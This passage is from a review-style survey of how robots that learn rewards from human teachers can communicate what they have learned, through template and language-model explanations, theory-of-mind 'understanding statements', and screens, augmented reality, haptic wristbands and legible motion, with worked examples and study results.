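Suppose the teacher neglected the laptop in her earlier demonstrations, but the robot announces that it is uncertain about height over the table. She gives three careful demonstrations of keeping the mug low. The robot gives them little weight in learning about the laptop, because it assumes that she was attending to height. It also assumes that she was attending to the laptop in her earlier demonstrations, so it takes their scattered distances from the laptop as strong evidence that she doesn't care about it, and becomes more confident in its mistake than it was before the announcement.

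*Asking Smarter Questions* simulates milder errors in diagnosis. When the robot listed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded what it had learned about that feature, so its reward was worse at first, until enough answers replaced the lost information. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that diagnostic errors carry over into the learning. The simulations can't show whether a person would notice the error and object.

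There is some reason to doubt that naming the uncertain feature helps. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, 2020) studied people who labelled examples for a model while seeing explanations of its predictions. The explanations helped them decide how far to trust the model, but also drew their answers towards its predictions and added to their mental workload. Their reactions depended partly on how well they knew the task. Labelling examples is different from guiding a robot arm, but a teacher who is told that the agent is unsure about height could easily be influenced in the same way.

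### Sentences written by language models

Some researchers use language models to explain agents in free text, which, unlike a template, is not limited to features on the robot's list. The usual worry is hallucination, meaning fluent but false statements. To limit it, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) first approximates the agent's policy with a decision tree, a series of simple tests that lead to an action. It then gives the language model only the tests that led to the action in question and asks for an explanation. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), reports that this approach greatly reduces hallucination and lets the user ask follow-up questions.

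Such an explanation could be accurate and still not help the mug robot's teacher. The robot's choice of route doesn't depend on the laptop, so a faithful tree contains no test for it, and the sentence would mention only how low the mug stays. She could ask whether the laptop matters, but she would already have to suspect that the robot doesn't account for it.

*GRACE* (2025) has the same limitation with the reward itself. It uses language models to write a reward function as a Python program from expert demonstrations and improve it over many rounds. A programmer can read and check the program, and translating it into sentences for anyone else should be fairly easy. But if the demonstrations never involved the laptop, the program may have no line about laptops.

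*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a set of human choices between texts into a short list of written principles. A language model proposes principles, and the method groups similar ones and keeps those that help a language model reproduce the original choices. The last step is a useful test of free text, much like the way He and colleagues test their sentences by editing answers. But a principle about something that never varied in the data can't help reproduce any choice, so the test would discard it even if the teacher cared about it a great deal. The words in each of these methods describe what the agent does or what the data support, whereas those in Merker and colleagues' template describe where the data are weak.

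Language models also make mistakes when they only have to pick out features from a text. In *PREDILECT* (2024), a model read people's written comments on a robot's behaviour and identified the features those people cared about. In 11.54% of cases it named a feature that the person had never mentioned. The robot still learned a better reward than from plain comparisons, about 0.8 against 0.6, so errors at that rate need not ruin the learning. But in that study, people were describing features to the robot. If a robot's own sentences to its teacher were wrong as often, roughly one request in nine would send the teacher to work on the wrong feature.

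## Choosing the message by what the teacher already believes

The message "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" doesn't depend on what the teacher believes. It helps a teacher who thinks the mug robot already avoids laptops, but does little for one who knows about this uncertainty and wrongly thinks the robot still tips its mugs. She may spend her next lesson on keeping the mug upright, which the robot has already learned.

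To choose a message for a particular teacher, the robot has to estimate what she thinks it knows. Psychologists call the ability to infer somebody's beliefs theory of mind. Inferring what somebody believes about one's own beliefs is second-order theory of mind, or ToM-2.

### What people do when they mean to teach

The reason to let a person choose the lessons is that she knows the goal, and the experiments in *Showing versus Doing* give good evidence that people use this knowledge when they teach. In the first, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned one based on how well a partner, who didn't know the goal, did after watching them. For two of the goals, one way of arriving made the choice of goal clearer. People who were teaching arrived that way 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those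 only doing the task.

In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid on which they lost points for stepping on tiles of certain colours. Those who were teaching walked over more kinds of safe tile than those who were not, and stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones would have done. They also revisited tiles more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10. These detours helped a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recover the true reward more accurately, even though the algorithm did not account for teaching. Someone teaching the mug robot might similarly carry the mug round the laptop twice.

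However, these teachers' learner was easy to keep track of, because their partner started out knowing nothing and the teachers got no updates on their partner's progress. The best next lesson for a partly trained robot depends on what it still has to learn.

### What knowing the goal is worth in bits

Information theory offers a way to measure the teacher's advantage. If a lesson rules out a share V of the reward functions that the robot still considers possible, the robot gains

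b = −log₂(1 − V)

bits. Ruling out half of them is worth 1 bit, and ruling out three quarters is worth 2.

Suppose the mug robot has learned its other two weights correctly, and eight laptop weights are still equally likely, from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. The teacher wants 0.3. Each lesson compares a low route near the laptop with a higher route further from it. Each pair has a break-even weight, above which the further route is better. For routes A and B, it is 0.075.

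If the robot picks the pair of routes, its best choice is a pair that breaks even at a weight of 0.175. Four weights will remain whichever route the teacher prefers, so the robot gains 1 bit. If the teacher picks, she can choose a pair that breaks even at 0.275. She prefers the further route, so only 0.3 and 0.35 remain, and the robot gains 2 bits. A second pair, which breaks even at 0.325, distinguishes between those two weights, so she needs two comparisons where the robot would need three.

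The robot could have asked about the 0.275 pair itself, but it would have expected to gain 2 bits only a quarter of the time and 0.42 bits otherwise, an average of 0.81. In general, if the robot gives one answer a probability of m, it expects to gain

H(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

bits, which is never more than 1. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni point out that this limit applies to every rule for choosing a two-way question without knowing the answer.

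The more precision the teacher wants, the greater her advantage over a learner who has to ask questions. In an example from *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018), a learner looking for a cut-off point between 0 and 1 needs about ten questions to find it to within 0.001. A teacher who knows the point needs only two examples at any precision, one just below it and one just above.

Bits measure how much a lesson rules out, but a lesson can rule out a wrong weight and still make the robot's estimate worse. The robot's estimate starts at 0.175, the average of the eight possible laptop weights. If the teacher begins with the pair that breaks even at 0.325, she rules out only 0.35, and the average falls to 0.15, further from her own weight of 0.3. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore treat a lesson's aim separately from how much it rules out.

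The type of feedback also affects how much it narrows the possible rewards. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed them most, because a demonstration implies that the path shown is at least as good as many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can also rank paths that no good teacher would demonstrate.

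### How teacher-model drift wastes lessons

The teacher can find her 2-bit lesson only if she knows which weights the robot still considers possible. Suppose somebody else in the house gives the robot the 0.275 comparison while she is out. The robot now has two possible laptop weights, but she thinks it has eight. Mirenzi and Admoni measure this drift in bits as well:

D = log₂(possibilities in the teacher's picture / possibilities the robot has left)

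Here D is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. When she comes home, she picks the 0.275 comparison and expects it to give the robot 2 bits. The robot gains nothing, because it has already learned what the comparison would teach it.

The loss is not always total. If a lesson would be worth bₜ bits according to the teacher's picture, its real value b satisfies

b ≥ bₜ − D

so drift can cost her at most D bits on that lesson. Mirenzi and Admoni also work out how drift changes:

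- A lesson that she doesn't see adds the bits the robot gained from it.
- Her own lesson adds the bits the robot gains and subtracts the bits she expected it to gain.
- A true statement from the robot about what it has learned subtracts the bits that the statement removes from her picture.

In the example, the wasted lesson adds 0 and subtracts 2, so the drift is gone. The teacher now correctly believes that two weights are left, but it took her a lesson to find out, and a statement from the robot could have corrected her without one. These sums are exact only if every comparison rules out the rewards that disagree with it. A robot that allows for mistakes would only treat those rewards as less likely.

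Like an unseen lesson, a robot's remarks can give its teacher a wrong idea of what it knows. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) describes how a robot that chooses its remarks only to speed up its own learning may repeat itself or change the subject. The teacher may then conclude that the robot is confused and teach it something it has already mastered.

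### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

Questions can mislead a teacher in the same way. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has learned to stack dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. It asks the teacher to compare a path that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and doesn't stack them. The robot will learn about height from the answer, but the teacher may think it is also unsure about stacking.

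Habibian and colleagues model what she infers from a question Q. They summarize the robot's learning as z*, a list of the average and spread of each feature in the behaviour that the robot would currently produce. The person considers different possible summaries z and expects questions to resemble them:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and spread of each feature across the paths in the question. If both paths stack the dishes but at different heights, the teacher should conclude that the robot has learned about stacking and is unsure about height. The model assumes that she remembers only the last few questions.

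The robot then picks the question with the highest value of

information the robot expects to gain + λ × probability the person gives to z*

With a large λ, the robot mostly asks questions that inform the person, but her answers can be useless to it. For instance, both paths might change height halfway and have the same average height, so the robot couldn't learn from her answer which height she prefers. A good compromise is to compare a path that stays low throughout with one that starts high and comes down to stack the dishes.

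The method could help the mug robot's teacher. When the laptop is in the middle of the table, the robot's learned behaviour is to pass close to it, so a revealing question would show her two routes that both pass close to the laptop. She would see that the robot's learned reward doesn't penalise this.

In an online survey, 50 people watched questions chosen only to be revealing and correctly identified which of three preferences the robot was unsure about. Habibian and colleagues then used a real robot arm to compare questions chosen only for information with compromise questions, chosen to be both informative and revealing. They tested two groups of ten people. The first group, which answered eight questions per task, found the compromise questions easier and more revealing, and rated the robot's final behaviour about the same with both kinds (p = 0.233).

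In the second group, compromise questions helped people judge what the robot had learned. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve compromise questions, people recognized that it hadn't learned this but had learned the other two preferences, whereas after twelve purely informative questions they were undecided about all three. In another task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. They typically stopped after about six compromise questions, but with purely informative questions they continued to the limit of twelve.

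People understood the robot better and did less work, though the robot didn't learn a better reward. Only ten people took part, but the difference between six questions and twelve is large. With this method, the robot still chooses the lesson, and each two-way question is still limited to 1 bit.

### Understanding statements

If the teacher chooses the lessons, the robot can reply to each one with a remark. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, studied such remarks in a game where a person teaches a sorting rule by placing cards in bins. Each card has a colour, fill, number and shape, with three possible values for each. There are 24 possible rules. One might put red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, and allow green cards in either.

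Callaghan and colleagues focus on two habits that could distort the human's teaching. One is the representativeness heuristic, which leads the teacher to keep playing cards that resemble the rule. She places red and blue cards but neglects those that would show the rule isn't about shapes. The other is confirmation bias, which leads her to expect the agent's remarks to be about the rule she has in mind.

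The agent keeps several models of its teacher, with these habits at different strengths, and raises the probability of the models that predicted her latest card. It uses these models to estimate what she thinks it knows. It usually makes a *confidence statement*, which begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if" and names a part of the rule. If she seems wrong enough about what the agent knows, it first makes an *understanding statement*. For example, it might say "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape" and then add that the rule could still be about fill. The teacher then has a reason to play a card that shows whether the rule is about shape or fill.

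The study analysed data from 30 people, who each taught three agents. One agent used understanding statements. The other two had no model of the teacher's beliefs and sometimes made two confidence statements instead, either when the ToM-2 model would have added an understanding statement or at random times. This is a careful design, because otherwise an agent might have had an advantage just because it said more.

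The researchers scored each card by how much information it gave the robot, as a share of what the best possible card would have given. By this measure, the robot's correction improved the next lesson. After two-part remarks, people played more informative cards if the remark included an understanding statement than if it consisted of two confidence statements, whether those were well timed (p < 0.0025) or random (p < 0.003).

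The improvement had only a modest effect on the whole session. People placed somewhat fewer cards before ending successfully with the understanding statements than with the well-timed confidence statements (p < 0.044), but the overall test across the three agents did not reach significance. Sessions were no shorter. People rated the feedback with understanding statements as more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others), but they were no more confident, and many couldn't tell the agents apart. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the game was too simple to show larger differences.

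A similar principle works for explaining plans. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), the robot estimates which states of mind the user thinks it might be in, then announces the action that best distinguishes its real state of mind from the others. The most informative actions were usually the last ones in the plan, which achieve the goal, because a listener can infer many of the earlier steps from them.

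### Aiming a statement at the teacher's error

The robot can state its understanding in sentences when there are only 24 rules, but a reward with continuous weights can't be picked from a short list. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore turn the understanding statement into a pair of behaviours, with the preferred one marked, that shows the teacher what the robot already believes. The teacher gives her lessons in the same form.

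The paper compares two ways of choosing the pair. A *mean statement* summarizes the robot's belief with a pair in which the preferred behaviour is better than the other on each feature in proportion to the robot's average weights. An *aimed statement*, which the paper calls a ToM-2 statement, also depends on the robot's estimate of what the teacher believes. From the pairs that agree with everything the robot still considers possible, the robot picks the one that rules out the most possibilities that the teacher wrongly thinks are still open.

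The teacher who missed the lesson about the laptop thinks eight weights are possible, but only 0.3 and 0.35 are left. A mean statement would show her that the robot prefers a mug that is upright, low and far from the laptop to one that is tipped, high and close. That preference holds under all eight weights, so the statement would rule none of them out. An aimed statement would show her the pair of routes that breaks even at a weight of 0.275, with the further route marked as better. This would rule out six of the eight weights and remove all 2 bits of drift. A statement about the pair that breaks even at 0.175 would also be true, but it would remove only 1 bit.

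In Mirenzi and Admoni's illustration with two features, the aimed statement also removes 2 bits, while the mean statement removes 0.68. Mean statements are weak because they rule out only reward functions that point more than 90° away from the robot's average, and a teacher whose beliefs are roughly correct has already ruled out nearly all of these.

### Four simulated teachers

Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers who took turns of two rounds each and never saw each other's lessons. In the conditions with statements, the robot made a statement at the start of each turn. The researchers counted the rounds until the robot reached an alignment of 0.8. This alignment is a form of feature alignment, measured as the average cosine similarity between the true weights and the weights that the robot considers possible. The number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of features, which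 ranged from 10 to 30. The last column uses the approximate rates to estimate the number of rounds for 20 features.

| Condition | Rounds per feature | Rounds for 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Robot chooses its own questions | 1.6 | 32 |
| Four teachers, no statements | 1.1 | 22 |
| Four teachers, aimed statements | 0.95 | 19 |
| Four teachers who always know what the robot has learned | 0.8 | 16 |

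Drift reduced the teachers' advantage over the robot's own questions by more than a third, and aimed statements recovered about half of that loss. Mean statements helped when there were 10 features, but with 20 or more they made no difference or did slight harm.

Even the teachers who received no statements beat a robot that chose its own questions, so drift has to be severe before it cancels the benefit of knowing the goal. The count also leaves out the time spent reading statements. With 20 features, the teachers would have to study about ten statements to save three rounds. For people, this may take more time than it saves if reading a statement takes nearly as long as giving a lesson. The simulated teachers understood every statement perfectly and could calculate the best response.

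### A study with a hidden co-teacher

Mirenzi and Admoni then tested 101 people online. Participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, with a picture of the correct arrangement in view. The reward had nine features, three for each object's position. In each lesson, participants built two arrangements, a better one and a worse one.

Each block had 16 rounds. A simulated co-teacher and the participant took turns teaching two rounds each, starting with the co-teacher. The co-teacher always had full access to what the robot had learned, and a screen hid its lessons from the participant. Every participant taught one block without statements, one with mean statements and one with aimed statements. In the blocks with statements, each of the participant's rounds began with one, and participants had to complete the sentence "The robot believes ..." before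 they could teach. For example, the robot might show that it had learned to put the cup to the right of the plate, and the participant could then teach that the cup also belongs behind it.

The researchers measured the robot's final alignment and how much regret participants removed in their own eight rounds. Regret is the true reward the robot would lose by acting on what it had learned. Each effect size is the average difference between conditions divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

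| Comparison | Final alignment | Regret removed in own rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed statements against none | 0.30 (p = 0.006) | 0.24 (p = 0.038) |
| Aimed against mean statements | 0.24 (p = 0.018) | 0.07 (p = 0.476) |

Aimed statements led to the best final alignment, and people taught better with them than with no statements, but the effects are small. If the differences followed a normal distribution, an effect size of 0.30 would mean that about 62% of people ended with a better-aligned robot after aimed statements than after none. If aimed statements had no benefit, that figure would be 50%.

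The evidence that aimed statements are better than mean ones is less clear. Aimed statements led to better final alignment, but participants reduced regret by about the same amount in their own rounds with either kind. This may be because alignment measures weights and regret measures behaviour, so a statement could help people correct a weight that made little difference to where the robot put the cup. Another possible reason is that final alignment also includes the rounds taught by the co-teacher, which always picked its lessons with full knowledge of the robot and so could work on whatever the participant had left undone. Comparing the alignment gained in participants' own rounds would help separate these explanations.

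The study also included blocks in which the robot chose the questions, but Mirenzi and Admoni don't analyse them in this paper, so it is still unclear whether people, who can't calculate the best pair, keep the advantage that simulated teachers have over a robot that asks its own questions. The paper also doesn't report participants' ratings of mental demand after each block, which would help show whether the statements were worth the effort of reading.

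### When the robot misjudges its teacher

An aimed statement has to agree with the robot's own belief, so if the robot misjudges the teacher, it will still tell her something true, though she may already know it. But the robot also assumes that she takes in every statement. If she was looking for a cloth and missed the pair about the laptop, the robot will treat her as informed and move on to other subjects, and she will give the redundant lesson anyway.

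Aimed pairs also can't help a teacher who thinks that an undecided robot has already learned something. Suppose all eight laptop weights are still open, but she believes that the robot has settled on 0.3. She is already considering too few weights, and a true pair can only rule out more. The robot can't truthfully say that it prefers route A or route B, because some of the eight weights favor A and others favor B. Mirenzi and Admoni's calculation of drift assumes that the teacher has only missed some lessons, which they acknowledge may not hold for a biased teacher. The sentences that Callaghan and colleagues use suit this teacher better because they name an alternative that the robot still considers possible. Aimed pairs would be more useful in a household where several people teach the same robot.

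Sentences can also confuse the teacher if the agent misreads what she is trying to do. In one of Callaghan and colleagues' simulations, an unbiased teacher wanted diamonds in bin 1. On the fifth turn, the agent told her that she seemed to want it to know that squiggles went there, but that diamonds were still possible. The simulated teacher carried on and soon succeeded. A person might have stopped to wonder what she had done to suggest squiggles, or doubted that the agent was following her at all.

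That doubt can make later statements less effective. In their 2025 proposal, Callaghan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people who think a learner is irrational may ignore its feedback and work through the cards in order. They propose that the robot estimate how rationally the teacher interprets its remarks and how rational she thinks the robot is. But her actions may have several explanations. A teacher who repeats the laptop lesson may think the robot hasn't learned it, or she may just want to emphasize it.

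Researchers don't yet have a good general account of how people decide what to teach that could be built into a robot. According to *Teaching is a Process*, current knowledge comes from theoretical classifications or from retrospective analyses of how teachers reacted to a robot. The paper also argues that much of the apparent noise in human teaching is better understood as communication. If so, a robot that treats the noise as bias could correct a teacher who was making a reasonable point.

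Asking the teacher directly would be a useful check. Mirenzi and Admoni had participants complete "The robot believes ..." to get them to think about each statement. A robot could also compare the teacher's answer with the intended message, and try a different pair if she wrote that she wasn't sure.

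## Screens, augmented reality, touch and motion

The previous sections compared what a robot might tell its teacher. The robot also needs a channel, a physical way to tell her, such as a screen, a headset, a wristband or its own movement.

Suppose the mug robot expects to take route A and is 60% sure the teacher wants this. A screen could show a picture of the table with the route drawn on it and "60%" beside it. An augmented-reality headset, which draws graphics over the wearer's view of the real scene, could show the route above the actual table and make it fainter when the robot is less sure. A wristband can't easily convey the shape of a route, but it can buzz where routes A and B split. The arm could also start moving slowly along route A.

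Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, give a formula for that last option. Their robot predicts the teacher's next action and moves or looks towards the place where it expects her to go, at a speed of

v = v_max × p

Here v_max is the robot's top speed and p is the probability it assigns to its prediction. If p is 0.6, the robot moves at 60% of its top speed.

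### Graphics that stay in view and alerts that interrupt

A teacher who is doing something else won't see even a clear graphic. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines a headset with a haptic wristband, which gets her attention through touch. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which of several known goals she wants and helps her reach it. The headset shows a path to each goal. A path disappears as the robot rules out its goal, and turns from grey to bright orange as the robot's confidence in that goal grows.

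The wristband squeezes and vibrates when the robot reaches a point where a wrong guess would be costly:

C(s) = Σ b(g) · (Q_g(s, a_g) − Q_g(s, a_r))

The sum runs over the possible goals. b(g) is the probability the robot gives to goal g, a_g is the best action for that goal, and a_r is the action the robot would take by itself. Q_g scores an action by the negative squared distance that would remain to the goal, so closer is better.

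In an invented example, a robot has to put a mug on one of two shelves 40 centimetres apart. It assigns equal probability to each shelf being the teacher's goal, and heads for the midpoint between them in steps of 10 centimetres. At 100 centimetres from the shelves, C is about 40, because the paths to both shelves are still nearly the same. At 20 centimetres it is about 166. With a threshold of 100, the wristband would stay still at first and alert the teacher when the robot got closer to the shelves. It would then vibrate alternately at the top and bottom of her wrist to prompt her to push the arm up or down, because that input would give the robot the most information about her goal.

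If the robot is certain of one goal, a_r equals a_g and C is zero, so the wristband gives no signal even if the goal is wrong. For example, a robot carrying a mug would never alert its teacher if it were certain that she didn't care about the laptop.

Mullen and colleagues compared four conditions:

| Condition | Where people saw the robot's guesses | How the robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | On a computer screen | Text on the same screen |
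| Augmented reality | Over the real scene | It didn't |
| Wristband | Nowhere | A squeeze and a vibration pattern |
| Augmented reality and wristband | Over the real scene | A squeeze and a vibration pattern |

Ten people used all four conditions in four tasks. In the first, they taught the robot where on the shelves to put a coffee cup, and whether to put it upright or on its side. In the second, the robot headed straight for an obstacle and was unsure whether to go through, over or round it. The other two involved putting a bottle of glue on the correct shelf, and halfway through one of these the robot forgot what it had learned. During the tasks, participants also played a game on a computer screen, which was placed so that they couldn't watch the game and the robot at once.

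With the headset and wristband together, people spent less time steering the robot than in any other condition (p < 0.01). They scored higher in the game in both conditions with the wristband than in the two without it (p < 0.01). The headset alone didn't save steering time compared with the screen (p = 0.55), although the researchers had expected it to save the most. Participants preferred the combination, but several found the headset uncomfortable.

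The combination also had the highest teaching efficiency, which is the final probability the robot assigned to the correct goal divided by the time the person spent steering. This is weaker evidence of better teaching than it sounds, because less steering time raises the score by itself. A robot that assigns 90% probability to the correct goal after ten seconds scores 0.09, while one that assigns only 60% after five seconds scores 0.12.

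Most of these comparisons changed the content as well as the channel. For instance, adding the wristband to the headset also added the request for help. The screen condition comes closest to a fair comparison with the headset and wristband, since it included both the guesses and a request. But its text indicated only that the robot had reached a critical point, while the vibrations also suggested a direction. The results support interrupting a busy teacher, but they don't show that touch is the best way to do it, since a beep might also have worked. Mullen and colleagues suggest that a well-placed screen with a wristband could do as well as the headset with a wristband.

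### Teaching a robot to assemble a chair

In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) ran a study that matched the content more closely. Twelve people taught a robot arm to fit the legs of a simple chair by stopping it and moving it to the right position. The robot learned a policy directly from these corrections, without learning a reward function, so the results apply to learned rewards only by analogy.

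The robot estimated its confidence by training several neural networks on the same corrections from different random starting points. It counted itself as confident where the networks' predictions of the next position agreed. This check might help the mug robot, because networks trained on lessons with the laptop at the edge of the table could make different predictions when the laptop is in the middle.

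In the *implicit* condition, people had to rely on the robot's movements alone. In the *screen* condition, a monitor showed a simulated robot with spheres at the positions it planned to reach. The spheres were green where the robot was confident and red where it was not. The third condition showed the planned positions in augmented reality, and a wristband inflated when the robot approached a position it was unsure about.

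With either explicit display, people always recognized which leg the robot was trying to fit, and their corrections concerned that leg. With movement alone, they misread the robot 35% of the time. One person saw the robot reach for the left-most leg and corrected it towards the right-most one. The final robot was also more accurate after either display than after movement alone (p < 0.05 for the screen and p < 0.001 for the headset and wristband). This is good evidence that explanations help people give better corrections and that the robot learns better as a result, although the displays also gave people more information than movement alone.

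The robot was then more accurate with the headset and wristband than with the screen (p < 0.001), though both gave the same information. Everyone already knew which leg the robot was working on, so that can't explain the advantage. Markers in the real scene may have made it easier to judge exactly where the robot would reach than a monitor, which flattens depth. But the researchers changed the picture and the alert together, so either could be responsible.

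People rated both displays as more intuitive and easier to interpret than movement alone, but only the screen scored significantly higher for trust and for how well the robot seemed to learn. The screen was also the most preferred on average, even though the robot was less accurate with it. Some participants complained that the headset was heavy, and one found the screen distracting because they had to look away from the robot.

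Habibian and colleagues checked their questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer questions meant to capture the same thing, and required at least 0.7. Four of the five scales with more than one question passed, but the scale for whether people had adapted to the robot reached only 0.64. That scale also showed no difference between conditions (p = 0.70), but this is weak evidence about whether people adapted. They measured preference with a single question, so its consistency couldn't be checked this way.

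### The same content through different channels

The review describes two other comparisons that kept the content fixed. Diehl and colleagues showed people simulated robot paths on a screen or in augmented reality and asked which were faulty. People made errors at the same rate with both, but preferred augmented reality. Kassem and colleagues gave people identical navigation information by sight, sound or touch. Sight worked better than sound or touch, and combining all three worked better than sight alone.

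Touch may be more useful when the teacher already has her hands on the robot. *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022) describes an inflatable plastic sleeve wrapped around a robot arm. The sleeve inflates when the robot is unsure and deflates when the robot is confident, so the teacher feels the robot's uncertainty as she guides it. People taught faster and gave better demonstrations with the sleeve than with a screen, and they preferred the sleeve.

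A sleeve can't convey much detail, though. People noticed a pressure difference of about 11.4%, which allows roughly ten distinguishable steps between 1 and 3 pounds per square inch, and only if they can compare each pressure with the last. Several inflatable rings can convey more than one signal, such as the robot's uncertainty about different features. People taught better when all the rings were in the small area they were already holding than when the researchers spread them along the arm. Both layouts used touch and differed only in location. As with the colour maps and planning grids in Sanneman and colleagues' experiments, it seems to help if people don't have to turn away from the task to get an explanation.

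In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), people gave demonstrations while receiving feedback by sight, touch or both on whether the robot could physically follow them. They tended to prefer touch to sight. The robot learned best when people received both, but whether touch or sight worked better alone depended on the task. In one task, touch produced the most feasible demonstrations but a less successful robot than sight did, so anyone comparing the two only by the feasibility of the demonstrations would have chosen the wrong one. The feedback was about the robot's physical limits rather than what it had learned, but the same could happen with feedback about a reward.

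These comparisons don't support a general ranking of channels. When the content was the same, augmented reality sometimes worked better than a screen, and sometimes people liked it more but it worked no better. The case for using two channels is a little stronger, at least when one of them can reach a teacher who is looking elsewhere.

### Showing a guess through movement or gaze

Huang and colleagues' 2019 method lets the teacher see the robot's guess without stopping the lesson. In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. When the learner gave feedback, it moved towards the bin it predicted and stated its guess before the object went into the correct bin. In a second study, a real robot gave feedback with its gaze. Across the two studies, feedback could improve people's estimates of what the learner had learned, change how they taught, and make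 the learner more accurate.

The robot's gaze was more effective when people knew what it meant. Without an explanation, some thought the robot had noticed the object or was just looking where it needed to. A number on a screen is less likely to cause this confusion.

In the researchers' simulations, feedback also sometimes improved teachers' understanding of the learner without improving their teaching. It helped simulated teachers choose better examples when the learner had only started with the wrong beliefs, but not when it lacked a necessary feature, because then no example could teach the task. Feedback still kept those teachers from overestimating the learner, so they could better judge when to give up. A person teaching a robot with no feature for laptops would benefit in the same way, since she could stop demonstrating and ask for a repair.

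### Legible motion

A robot can also change the path it takes so that its goal is clear. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it, a definition that *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) attributes to Dragan and colleagues. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal, usually the shortest or cheapest path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a measure of legibility that can be written for separate moments as

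legibility = Σ f(t) · P(g* | ξ₀→ₜ) / Σ f(t)

P(g* | ξ₀→ₜ) is the probability an observer assigns to the true goal g* after seeing the path up to time t, and f(t) weights earlier moments more heavily.

Suppose a robot carries a mug to the right-hand one of two neighbouring coasters. At four moments along a straight path, an observer judges the probability that the robot is heading for the right-hand coaster to be 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the robot curves out to the right first, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1. Averaged with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, these give a legibility score of 0.64 for the straight path and 0.85 for the curve. The curve is longer and less predictable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that exaggerating a movement can make it more legible but less predictable.

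Legible motion could mislead a teacher who is inferring a reward. She normally assumes that the robot takes the best path under its reward, but a legible path is exaggerated and therefore not the best one. If the laptop is on the left, she could mistake a curve to the right, meant to indicate the coaster, for an attempt to avoid the laptop. Mullen and colleagues also distinguish a robot's intent from what it has inferred. A legible path shows the robot's goal, but not the alternatives it is considering or how sure it is.

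### Whether legible motion improves corrections

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether legible motion helps people correct a robot. Sixty people each watched an arm place 64 coloured shapes and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. Without help, the competent robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials and the incompetent one in 25%. The robot's motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading, with ten people in each of the six combinations. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan.

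| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at first correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
| Path remaining at first correction, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |

People let fewer mistakes pass from the competent robot than from the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought people would trust the competent robot. They suggest that people held the competent robot to a high standard and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail. This is unfortunate for teaching, because a robot that has learned little most needs its mistakes corrected.

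Legibility had no significant effect on missed or needless corrections, and the study found no evidence that it made people step in earlier. This may be partly because in half of the planned failures the robot missed the holes but ended near the correct one, so seeing its general direction clearly would not have helped people tell these failures from successes. With ten people per combination, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

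The results also matter for robots that treat silence as approval. Each person with the incompetent robot saw 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. At the rates in the table, about 26% of the trials people left alone would have been failures, compared with about 1% for the competent robot. The paper instead reports 4.1% for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one, and advises researchers to be more careful about reading silence as approval when the robot is competent. Those figures don't fit the paper's other rates, which suggest more care is needed when the robot is incompetent.

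### People prefer different formats

A format that is best on average may not suit a particular teacher. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, had 17 people direct a simulated self-driving car through an unfamiliar city. At each junction the car suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a saliency map. After the first task, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations included an irrelevant feature, such as the time of day, to signal the error.

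On average, people ranked sentences first, maps second and trees last, but 20% preferred trees to maps. Sentences also led people to accept bad advice less often than maps did (p < 0.01), but more than a quarter of participants did best with another format. Several people performed worst with the format they liked most.

Some of this variation is probably chance, since each person completed only three main tasks per format. The warning signs may also have been easier to spot in some formats than in others, because a sentence can name an irrelevant feature, while a map has to show it by highlighting part of a scene.

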